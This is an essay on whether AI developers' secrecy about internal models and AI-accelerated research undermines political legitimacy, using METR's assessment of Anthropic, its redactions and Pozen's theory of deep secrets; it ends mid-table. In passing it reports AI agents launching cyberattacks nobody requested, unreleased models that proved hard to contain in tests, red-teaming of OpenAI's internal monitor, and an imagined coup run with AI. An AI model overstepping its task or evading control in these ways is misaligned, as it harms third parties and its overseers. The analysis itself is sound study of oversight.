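# When corporate secrecy about AI capabilities becomes a threat to political legitimacy

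## Political legitimacy, company secrets and AI used inside its developer

Companies keep secrets from their rivals, their customers and the state. The law mostly allows this, and hardly anyone objects to most of these secrets. Secrecy about AI is harder to judge. The companies that build the most capable AI systems use them in-house before selling them, sometimes for months, and during that time outsiders may not know that a system exists or what it can do. If such a system could change who holds power in a country, by giving its owner an edge in persuasion, in cyberattacks or in the research that produces still better AI, keeping it secret is no longer obviously a private business decision. Whether and when that secrecy wrongs the political community is a question about political legitimacy.

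### Legitimacy and accountability

Political legitimacy is the quality that makes power over a community rightful, rather than just effective or accepted. A junta has effective power if people obey it, and they may even like it, but it may still have no right to give orders.

That is the normative sense of the word, but social scientists mostly use a descriptive one, which goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. For Weber, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, a regime is legitimate when the people living under it believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its laws. Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, illustrate the difference with the World Trade Organization (WTO). People who disagree about whether the WTO is legitimate usually disagree about whether it has the right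 to rule, which an opinion poll could not settle.

The normative sense of legitimacy is the one that matters here. The descriptive sense is less useful than usual because people cannot believe a power is rightful if they have never heard of it. A survey of public trust in an AI company records what people think of the company they know, so its results are not evidence that they accept or reject a capability the company has hidden.

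Legitimacy is also different from good conduct. The American philosopher John Rawls held that legitimacy demands less than justice, so an unjust institution can still be legitimate. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit adds that a state may impose a just social order and still lack legitimacy because of how it imposed it. Rawls thought a just but illegitimate order was impossible. The disagreement matters for AI companies because a developer with secret power and excellent intentions would closely resemble Pettit's case.

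It is less clear whether the concept of political legitimacy applies to companies. Philosophers once applied it only to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most now find this too narrow, but it describes extending the concept to international and global institutions. For Buchanan and Keohane, ruling includes issuing rules and attaching consequences to breaking them. The WTO does this, but it is not obvious that a software company does, so anyone who calls an AI developer's power illegitimate needs to explain what kind of power it is.

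Accountability is a relation in which a holder of power must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. This strict definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which objects to using the word as a catch-all for good intentions. A minister, for example, has to report to parliament, face members' questions and judgement, and possibly resign. Different bodies can do the judging and the punishing, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it. But if no consequence is possible, the minister is only supplying information. For the same reason, Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite for accountability and not as a form of it. A company that publishes an account of its own AI, but chooses what goes in and takes no questions, has been open up to a point without being accountable to anyone.

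### Why a soft-drink recipe raises no question of legitimacy

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not generally know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines the term broadly, so formulas, designs, methods, processes, programs and codes can qualify. The definition does not depend on what the information is about or how much power it brings, though other parts of the law make exceptions for whistleblowers and the public interest.

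The stock example of a trade secret is a soft drink recipe. It gives its owner an advantage over other drinks makers, but a fragile one, since the statute allows rivals to work out the recipe by reverse engineering. Customers who dislike the drink can buy another, and nobody has to obey the owner or depend on its goodwill. Public decisions don't depend on knowing the flavourings either. A legislature can debate a sugar tax, and inspectors can test the drink, without seeing the recipe.

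The answer would be different if the formula hid an addictive ingredient that no laboratory test could detect. Legislators writing rules for soft drinks would then misunderstand what they were regulating, so they would have a legitimate interest in the secret, even though it would still be a soft-drink recipe and quite possibly still a trade secret.

### Frontier developers and internal models

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. An internal model is an AI model that its developer uses but has not made available to the public. Internal models are often released later. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in March 2023. So when ChatGPT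 came out in November 2022, OpenAI already had a considerably better model than the one the public was using. For a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access and later release as separate events.

A developer's capability lead is how far its best model, released or not, is ahead of the best model anyone else has. Outsiders who compare released models see only part of this lead.

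Research speedup is how much faster a developer improves its AI because AI does part of the research. The best public example comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused 80% of the extra pace, the research speedup is about 1.8. This figure is uncertain because estimates of the overall acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders also cannot easily check it, because Anthropic redacted most of what the assessors considered the most informative evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration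 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Output figures are a poor substitute for measuring how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day as a few years earlier, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, but still infers, on assumptions that some colleagues dispute, that each researcher's effective output has more than doubled. Even that would not double the pace of research, because research also depends on computing power.

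### Where the question came from

In early 2025 most AI safety work, including developers' own policies and the work of outside testers such as METR, concentrated on testing models before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short post from January 2025, argued that this was the wrong focus. Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it. Even before release, thieves may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. Governments already require people who work with dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology to take security precautions long before there is any product, and METR wanted the same for AI.

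Most of the post is about safety in this ordinary sense, but it also makes two political claims. The first is that developing such models in secret puts the public at risk without its "knowledge or consent". The second is that if very capable models are going to give their developers immense power or radically change society, the public has a right to understand what is going on, so that people can give input or prepare. METR gives a modest example of preparation, in which people who know that an image generator stripped of its safeguards can produce photorealistic fakes will distrust pictures that would otherwise fool them.

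METR did not call for full disclosure. It acknowledged that transparency sometimes reduces security, and that hiding a model's existence itself gives some protection. It compared the situation to newly found software flaws, which a responsible researcher discloses but does not announce immediately. In the post, METR states the right to understand as a belief and does not argue for it.

Three months later, Stix and colleagues described a mechanism behind the political worry. A developer uses its best model for AI research, which produces a better model that takes over the research, and the loop repeats. In their example, algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that after a year, training a model to the same performance takes a third of the computing power. AI assistance then raises the yearly factor from three to nine. At that rate, what used to be a year's progress takes half a year,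 because 9^(1/2) = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but in the terms used here it is a research speedup of two.

That pace was hypothetical in April 2025. Nineteen months later, METR estimated about the same pace at Anthropic, but it looked at task performance rather than algorithmic efficiency, so the match should not be given much weight.

Stix and colleagues argue that this kind of loop could go unnoticed because the gains could come almost entirely from better software. Outsiders have so far followed AI progress partly by watching chips, data centres and power consumption, and the loop might need no unusual amount of any of them. This argument assumes that faster research won't require many more chips for experiments. If it does, outsiders will be able to see the increase.

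They also expect little to hold such a company back, since regulators move slowly and a workforce made up mainly of AI systems will not strike. The company might acquire abilities associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, with no election or constitution to restrain their use. The report calls the possible result a "legitimacy crisis". This could happen without anyone planning it, as governments grow dependent on a company's AI for strategic work and start to defer to its advice. It could also be deliberate. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, but a small group inside a developer might use AI in their place.

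All of this is hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about internal use. Their evidence that developers hold models back is a handful of cases like GPT-4. Those cases show a gap between what a company has and what the public has seen, but not that anyone gained political power from it.

### Two complaints about secrecy

METR's phrase about giving input or preparing runs together two complaints that are worth pulling apart.

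The power complaint is that the company has power over people who cannot hold it to account. If this complaint is right, the company's power is illegitimate. The ignorance complaint is that voters and legislators decide on defence, taxes, schooling and AI itself without facts that the company has. This can damage the legitimacy of the state's own decisions, even if the company never coerces anyone.

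The complaint about power and the complaint about secrecy can each arise without the other. A developer might publish full details of a model so far ahead of everything else that no government could restrain its owner. Everybody would be well informed, but the complaint about power would remain. Another developer might have an internal model that could do most of a country's clerical work, but use it only for its own bookkeeping and be willing to obey any law that parliament passed. If parliament adopted a thirty-year plan for pensions and job training on the assumption that no such system would exist for decades, the plan would rest on a mistake that the company could have corrected, even though the company had ruled over nobody.

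The two complaints also need different remedies. Timely disclosure almost completely resolves the complaint about ignorance but only partly resolves the one about power, because accountability also requires someone who can ask questions and impose consequences based on the answers.

How much weight the ignorance complaint deserves depends on what makes a decision legitimate, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that a decision is legitimate if the procedure was fair, even if the voters were misinformed. Others hold that legitimacy depends partly on the quality of the decisions, or on how well the process takes account of what is true, so keeping important facts out of the process undermines legitimacy. Even on the second view, ignorance alone is not enough to support the complaint, because legislators never know everything. Someone must also have withheld a fact that bears heavily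 on the decision.

### The argument in four premises

The main argument for treating this kind of secrecy as a threat to legitimacy builds on the power complaint. It has four premises:

1. Internal AI can give a company power over matters that a political community is entitled to decide.
2. Such power is legitimate only if those subject to it can hold its holder to account.
3. They cannot do so without knowing that the power exists and roughly how large it is.
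4. Concealment withholds that knowledge.

A company that gains such power from an internal model therefore holds it illegitimately for as long as the company conceals it. The first premise is only that internal AI *can* give a company such power, so the conclusion does not apply to a developer whose internal models give it no such power. The word "roughly" in the third premise limits what the company would have to reveal, since people can know that a power exists, and about how large it is, without seeing the code behind it.

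## What AI developers disclosed about their internal models by late 2026

Outsiders can only partly determine whether any developer conceals power of this kind. A developer conceals a capability, in the sense used here, if it keeps people from knowing that the capability exists or roughly how large it is. A developer that announces a capability and its approximate size but withholds the evidence has partially disclosed it. Some facts that look suspicious, such as the lack of an outside study, do not show either concealment or partial disclosure.

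Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic is the most secretive developer. Outsiders know about its redactions because it gave assessors access and let them report that it had removed material, whereas a company that gives assessors no access has no such redactions to report.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train a model), headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

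METR's access was unusually deep. Its own list of what Anthropic shared, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes metrics from different stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models and even forecasts for a model that did not exist yet. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models. METR knew those models only through Anthropic's records and staff.

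METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. The terms let METR tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

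### How much faster, and how much of it is AI

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was designed by the research group Epoch AI and combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimates the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

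The real uncertainty is wider than the interval. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. That choice matters a lot, since the figure drops to 1.4 when METR adds models from other developers. METR says this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

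METR also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team supported the overall estimate of a doubling relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but they said a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result, and nobody knows how far the gains extend to more open-ended work.

How much of this speedup AI caused matters for the political argument, because a speedup caused by AI can produce better AI and so a further speedup. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It subjectively estimated AI's share at about 80% for October 2026, but thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because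 each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it conflicts less than it seems to with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more researchers would have to get done for progress to double. AI progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,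 the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get four to nine times (2² to 3²) as much done. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The estimate depends on a very simple formula, and Cotra allows that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

In a rival explanation, AI does much less of the research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a page of running comments called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, responded to METR by pointing to what had happened at OpenAI. In 2024 the scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast, around the time that reasoning models appeared, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering it. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because the agents of the time were not good enough. The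 scores of Anthropic's models sped up once, by about the same amount, in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. If so, this might also help explain the drop to 1.4, because OpenAI's earlier acceleration would already be part of the industry's baseline.

METR's own doubts about late 2025 partly support this view. METR still believes that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, and it may have a good answer to nostalgebraist. Readers cannot tell whether it does because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, as Cotra points out.

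### What the redactions leave out

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it. Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

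The reason is plausible. If a use of AI makes training faster, a description of it would be valuable to competitors, and people who worry about the pace of AI would not want every developer to copy it. But the same reason applies to nearly everything worth knowing about a research speedup, since whatever best explains one company's speedup is probably also what other companies would most like to copy.

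Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published while METR was still at work, described more broadly what the company cannot share. It said some information about Anthropic's safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said it hoped evaluators would come to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Everyone else would still know less than the evaluators, because they would see only the evaluators' conclusions and whatever evidence the company allowed.

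The redactions make this disclosure partial. Readers of METR's assessment can learn that Anthropic's progress has sped up, by roughly how much, and that AI is probably the main reason, but they cannot check these findings. If the public only needs to know that a power exists and roughly how large it is, METR's report may be enough, provided people have good grounds to trust METR.

### Two versions of the August risk report

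Anthropic gave METR a fuller account of the speedup from AI than it gave the public. Its August 2026 public report, one of its periodic reports on the risks of its models, acknowledged a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version given to METR, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

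The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a cutoff at 2. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, progress counts as dramatically accelerated once it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

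The public version was not false, and it expressed some uncertainty. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had become less confident in the claim because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer registered improvements in the models. A careful reader might have guessed that the true number was higher. But Anthropic told METR, and not the public, that it was plausible it had already passed two. It is hard to see how publishing that sentence would have helped a competitor train a better model. Anthropic therefore concealed something, though something small. The public knew about the speedup and its rough size, but not that Anthropic was unsure whether it had crossed its own threshold.

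METR's publications on 5 November made the private wording public after a delay of about 12 weeks. Anthropic had the right to redact it and evidently chose not to. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old pace, they progressed as much in those 12 weeks as they previously would have in five or six months.

The previous report, from February, had a different weakness. Anthropic argued in it that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence, but later tests of the model had persuaded it. Nothing in this suggests that Anthropic was hiding a capability.

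### What Anthropic volunteered

Anthropic has also disclosed a good deal voluntarily. In September its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Mowshowitz reports that the documents Anthropic publishes alongside new models also gave figures, at least 1.5 in one case and about 1.7 in another. Cotra reports that when the company filed to sell shares, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

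Anthropic has even published results for models that customers could not yet use. In one recurring internal test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made the code run about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August risk report, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it had no duty to disclose. His praise is conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, which ordinary readers cannot check.

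Even so, well-informed outsiders underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. Mowshowitz thinks they should have known better, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time how fast things were moving. He has a point, but a company that is about to sell shares has an obvious motive to describe its technology as powerful, so it was also reasonable to discount what it said. People learn more from the same figure when METR backs it.

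### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Outsiders cannot tell from a developer's research speedup how much better its unreleased models are than its public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum page, makes a rough estimate from a chart in METR's assessment that shows index scores for both. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public models, and the gaps in score are 1.6 to 1.7 points. Anthropic's models have lately gained about 29 points a year, so the gap is about three weeks of progress.

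This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because it measures something narrow. Brinsa explains that METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, so that they could be placed on the same timeline as public ones. If the chart dates public models the same way, the three weeks leave out any wait between internal use and release, which lasted six months for GPT-4. The comparison also covers only two models, and dprkay assumes that each is closely related to the public model with the same date.

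The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. nostalgebraist is right that public scores show Anthropic's acceleration, but Mowshowitz argues that a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, could explain those scores alone. With the internal models included, a single jump no longer fits, and the faster pace appears to have lasted. dprkay prefers a mixture, a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On any of these readings, outsiders could see that Anthropic had sped up but could not easily see that the faster pace had continued.

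Less than three weeks after METR's report, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, a story for Axios, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

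OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputes the gap or says how large it is.

"Far more powerful" is the opinion of anonymous employees, not a measurement. It is hard to reconcile with a gap of three weeks, although both could be true. METR's work at Anthropic ended in October, and the employees may have had newer models in mind. The three-week figure also compares models of the same date. If the employees are right, both companies are concealing something important. The public knows that the companies have better models in-house but not even roughly how much better, so nobody outside can judge how much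 power the models give their owners.

Companies sometimes publicize their best internal models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Anthropic publicized both the model's existence and its ability to do something no human had managed. Mills adds that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Yet a proof in number theory is poor evidence of whether the same model can break into an electric utility's network or win over voters, abilities that bear more directly on power and that a company has less reason to show off.

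### Other developers

The evidence about OpenAI comes largely from security tests and accidents. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, records that in October 2026 one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. The list includes no assessment of research speedup at OpenAI like the one at Anthropic.

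Some information about internal models became public because of accidents. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible, and Amodei treats the incident as a warning to the whole industry. METR's president later gave written testimony about it to the US Senate. OpenAI has also published a short report, to which dprkay links, on a breach of its own research infrastructure during an evaluation in July. The public therefore knows something about how OpenAI's internal systems go wrong, but this disclosure is partial because incident reports leave out the abilities that worked as intended.

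Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclosed even less. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were all on METR's February 2025 list of published safety policies, which included no Chinese developer. These policies set out how a company intends to test for severe risks and reduce them, but a company can publish and follow one without telling anybody what models it has in-house.

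Without assessments like Anthropic's from these companies, outsiders cannot compare their research speedups with Anthropic's, and can estimate any company's capability lead only from the models that its competitors have chosen to reveal. The lack of an assessment does not show that a company is concealing anything, since its best models may already be on sale, or AI may have sped up its research less than Anthropic's. More assessments may follow, because Anthropic reports that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

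## Deep and shallow secrets

METR told readers of its assessment that Anthropic had withheld evidence from them, so they can ask for the evidence, dispute the company's reasons for redacting it, or trust the findings less. If another developer had secretly doubled its pace of research, outsiders could do none of these things, because they would not know there was anything to ask about.

The evidence behind Anthropic's speedup is a shallow secret, because outsiders know that it exists but not what it contains. The other developer's speedup would be a deep secret, because outsiders would not suspect that it exists. Both terms come from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, whose book *Legal Secrets* (1988) is about when courts let people keep secrets from those they deal with.

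### Secrets between two people

Suppose a manager holds a closed-door meeting about an employee's performance. The discussion is a shallow secret if the employee knows about the meeting but not what was said, and a deep secret if she doesn't know the meeting happened. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), a law review article that applied Scheppele's distinction to government, gives this example.

An employee who knows about the meeting can ask what happened, defend her record, start looking for another job or decide that it isn't worth the trouble. If she doesn't know about it, she can't search, object or protect herself, however careful or clever she is. For this reason Scheppele presumed deep secrets to be unjust and thought the law should require people to disclose them unless there was a compelling reason not to. The presumption has to allow for exceptions, since deep secrets include things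 like surprise birthday parties.

The presumption rests on a theory about which rules people would accept. Saks (1990), reviewing the book in *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law*, explains that Scheppele imagines people choosing the rules before they know which side of a dispute they will be on. They would want protection from secrets that could ruin them, but they would mostly let people keep shallow secrets, because they could take their chances with those.

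Scheppele holds that even a shallow secret must be disclosed when one party had a far worse chance of finding it out than the other. By that standard, knowing about Anthropic's redactions does little to settle whether the company may withhold the evidence. Outsiders know that the evidence exists, but however hard they tried, they could not reproduce it without the company's internal data.

### Lies, hype and ignorance

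Scheppele defines a secret as information that someone intentionally conceals. This definition excludes several things that people tend to treat as secrecy when they argue about AI companies.

A company cannot conceal what it does not know, so an ability that a model's developer has never noticed may be dangerous but is not a secret. However, a company can conceal its decision not to test a model.

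A developer can keep a deep secret for years without saying anything false, simply by never raising the subject. But lies do help, and Pozen notes that secrets tend to be deeper when officials actively try to mislead observers. If a company says it has no internal models, a legislator who has been wondering about them may stop wondering.

Hype leads people to believe that a company has power it doesn't have, which is the opposite of the mistake secrecy causes. It can still leave people badly informed once they learn to discount even true announcements.

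### From two people to a country

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson apply the distinction to secrets that officials keep from citizens. Citizens who know that something is being withheld can challenge the officials and demand to see it. They can't do this with a deep secret, because they don't know it exists, and related information is also less likely to emerge. While Scheppele objected that a deep secret deprives a person of a choice, Gutmann and Thompson object that it deprives the public of oversight.

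Pozen thinks both accounts are too simple for a government. The same programme may be familiar to one agency, partly known to another and unimaginable to everyone else, which makes it both deep and shallow. He therefore treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on four factors.

The simplest measure of a secret's depth is how many people know it exists. Pozen's running example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only a few people at the agency and the White House know about the plot, the secret is very deep and likely to stay that way, since few people could leak it or reveal it by accident.

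The kinds of people who know a secret also matter. Intelligence officers have similar training and habits, so adding ten more to the circle would change little. A few Justice Department lawyers might change a lot, because their job is to enforce the law, and American law forbids assassination.

How deep a secret is also depends on how much outsiders know, including whether they understand roughly what is being withheld and how they might find out. Published rules give them some of this knowledge. Rules for classifying documents, for example, show the public that officials classify documents and on what grounds, without revealing anything about a particular document.

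The last measure is when outsiders find out. If the CIA announces the plot the day after the prime minister's death, everybody learns everything, but too late to influence the decision. Pozen would still count the plot as a deep secret.

A secret is deepest when a small group of similar officials conceals its existence, so that nobody else can learn about, check or influence what the group does with it. It is shallowest when ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something relevant and can make some guess at what it is.

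### The problem of specification

To measure a secret's depth, one must first say what the secret is, and the result depends heavily on the description. Pozen calls this the problem of specification.

During the Second World War the United States government carried out radiation experiments on human subjects, which Gutmann and Thompson count as a deep secret. But Congress had declared war publicly, and everybody expected the president to develop military methods in secret. The experiments were therefore a shallow secret if described as secret war work, but a deep one if described as exposing people to radiation, which hardly anyone could have imagined. The atomic bomb raises the same difficulty, because the public expected a weapons programme but not a nuclear one.

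A much older commercial case has the same structure. As Saks recounts, a trader named Organ learned that a treaty had ended the War of 1812 before most people in New Orleans heard the news, and bought up goods that a British blockade had made unsellable. A day later, prices rose by 30 to 50 per cent. The seller claimed fraud, but the Supreme Court held in 1817 that Organ had not been obliged to share the news. Like any merchant in a blockaded port, the seller knew that the war would end some day and that somebody would hear first, but he had no idea that this had already happened.

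Pozen suggests asking what people had notice of and what they would ordinarily expect, but he offers no general solution. His approach helps with radiation experiments but helps less with AI, because informed people expect very different things from it.

### Why deep secrets are harder to justify

Pozen accepts that governments need secrets. Secrecy keeps plans from enemies, protects the privacy of people in government files and lets officials speak frankly. These reasons usually justify hiding a secret's contents but not its existence. For example, the public knows that Supreme Court justices discuss their cases in private, and this knowledge doesn't seem to hinder their deliberations.

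The costs, on the other hand, increase with depth. Outsiders who have never heard of a plan cannot correct its mistakes or tell the planners something useful. A small group that nobody questions is also more prone to groupthink and abuse.

Deep secrecy is sometimes useful, because even a hint would defeat the purpose. Pozen imagines that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, discovers a new virus and does not yet know how dangerous it is. Even a vague announcement might cause panic, so the agency says nothing, which will look wise if the virus turns out to be harmless. The agency is an expert on viruses, but it has no special skill in weighing the risk of panic against people's interest in taking precautions. By keeping the virus a deep secret, it makes that choice alone. An AI developer is in much the same position when it decides whether the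 public can handle the news of what its model can do.

Pozen's democratic argument against deep secrets is that voters cannot sensibly consent to actions they will know nothing about. Pozen compares a vote to allow such actions to a vote to give up voting. Voters can, however, agree in advance that officials may hide certain kinds of things, such as the names of undercover agents, and judge the results afterwards. Deep secrets also distort how people understand events. If the CIA kills a prime minister and nobody finds out, the public will attribute the death to chance or blame the wrong people. Pozen adds that deep secrets are more likely to fail Kant's publicity test, because their keepers can defend them only to one another.

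The constitutional argument is specific to the United States. The constitution mentions secrecy once, in a clause that requires each house of Congress to keep a journal but lets it leave parts out of the published version. Pozen concedes that the text, the history and the case law can be used to argue for or against government secrecy in general. He thinks they weigh heavily against deep secrecy, because Congress, the courts and the president can restrain one another only if each knows what the others are doing. For example, Congress cannot cut the budget of a programme it doesn't know about, and courts cannot review it if nobody knows enough to sue.

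### Disclosing that there is a secret

The usual tools of open government do not work well on deep secrets. Under the Freedom of Information Act, people who want government records have to describe them reasonably well, which they can't do if they have no idea that the records exist. Lawsuits have the same weakness.

Pozen's preferred remedy is second-order disclosure, which reveals that a secret of a certain kind exists without revealing its content. The US president already has to report to Congress after authorising a covert action. Sweden goes further and has its departments list their documents in an official register, so people know what they can request, even if the request may be refused. Disclosure rules can also give some audiences more information than others. Under a 2008 law, four congressional committees receive the important rulings of the court that approves foreign intelligence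 surveillance, while the public is guaranteed only overall statistics.

An equivalent rule for AI might require a developer to report whenever AI had sped up its research by more than a set factor, without having to explain how. The speedup would then be a shallow secret. Outsiders could debate it and demand more information, while the developer could keep its methods secret.

Pozen acknowledges several limits. Nobody can list in advance everything that voters might need to know, so he suggests asking about general types of activity and the reasons for them. Officials may ignore the rule, though they would then be breaking the law and would face consequences if anyone found out. Small disclosures also add up. A rival who learns that a threefold research speedup is possible has a reason to look for it, and may combine that fact with others to work out how the company achieved it.

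When the public cannot be told anything, Pozen would have officials tell another branch of government, or failing that another agency, or at least more kinds of people within the same agency. It helps if those people can act on what they learn. Presidents have sometimes briefed only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in Congress and the heads of its intelligence committees, and the Bush administration often tried to stop them from discussing the briefings even with staff who had security clearance. Pozen says that a secret remains deep if the eight have no real ability to challenge it and the rest of Congress knows nothing. Likewise, an AI developer's secrets would remain deep if it told an outside evaluator everything but barred the evaluator from disclosing any of it.

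### Three secrets about AI, scored

Pozen's measures apply to AI developers with some adjustment. The relevant sorts of people are researchers, safety staff, directors, outside evaluators, officials and the public. The table below gives each measure 0 points at the shallow end, 1 in between and 2 at the deep end, so the deepest possible secret scores 8. Pozen uses no numbers and doubts that there is a neat formula. Adding up the points simplifies matters by treating the four measures as equally important.

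In the first case, which is invented, AI has tripled a developer's pace of research, only a few dozen of its researchers know, and nobody outside the company will suspect anything until it has acted on its lead. The second case is Anthropic's speedup, which METR confirmed while the company redacted much of the evidence. The third is the unreleased Claude model that Anthropic announced through the model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Each case appears twice, with a different description of the secret each time.

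| Case | The secret, as described | How many know | What sorts | How much | When | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuspected speedup | AI has tripled the company's pace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Unsuspected speedup | The company uses AI in its research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed speedup | Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
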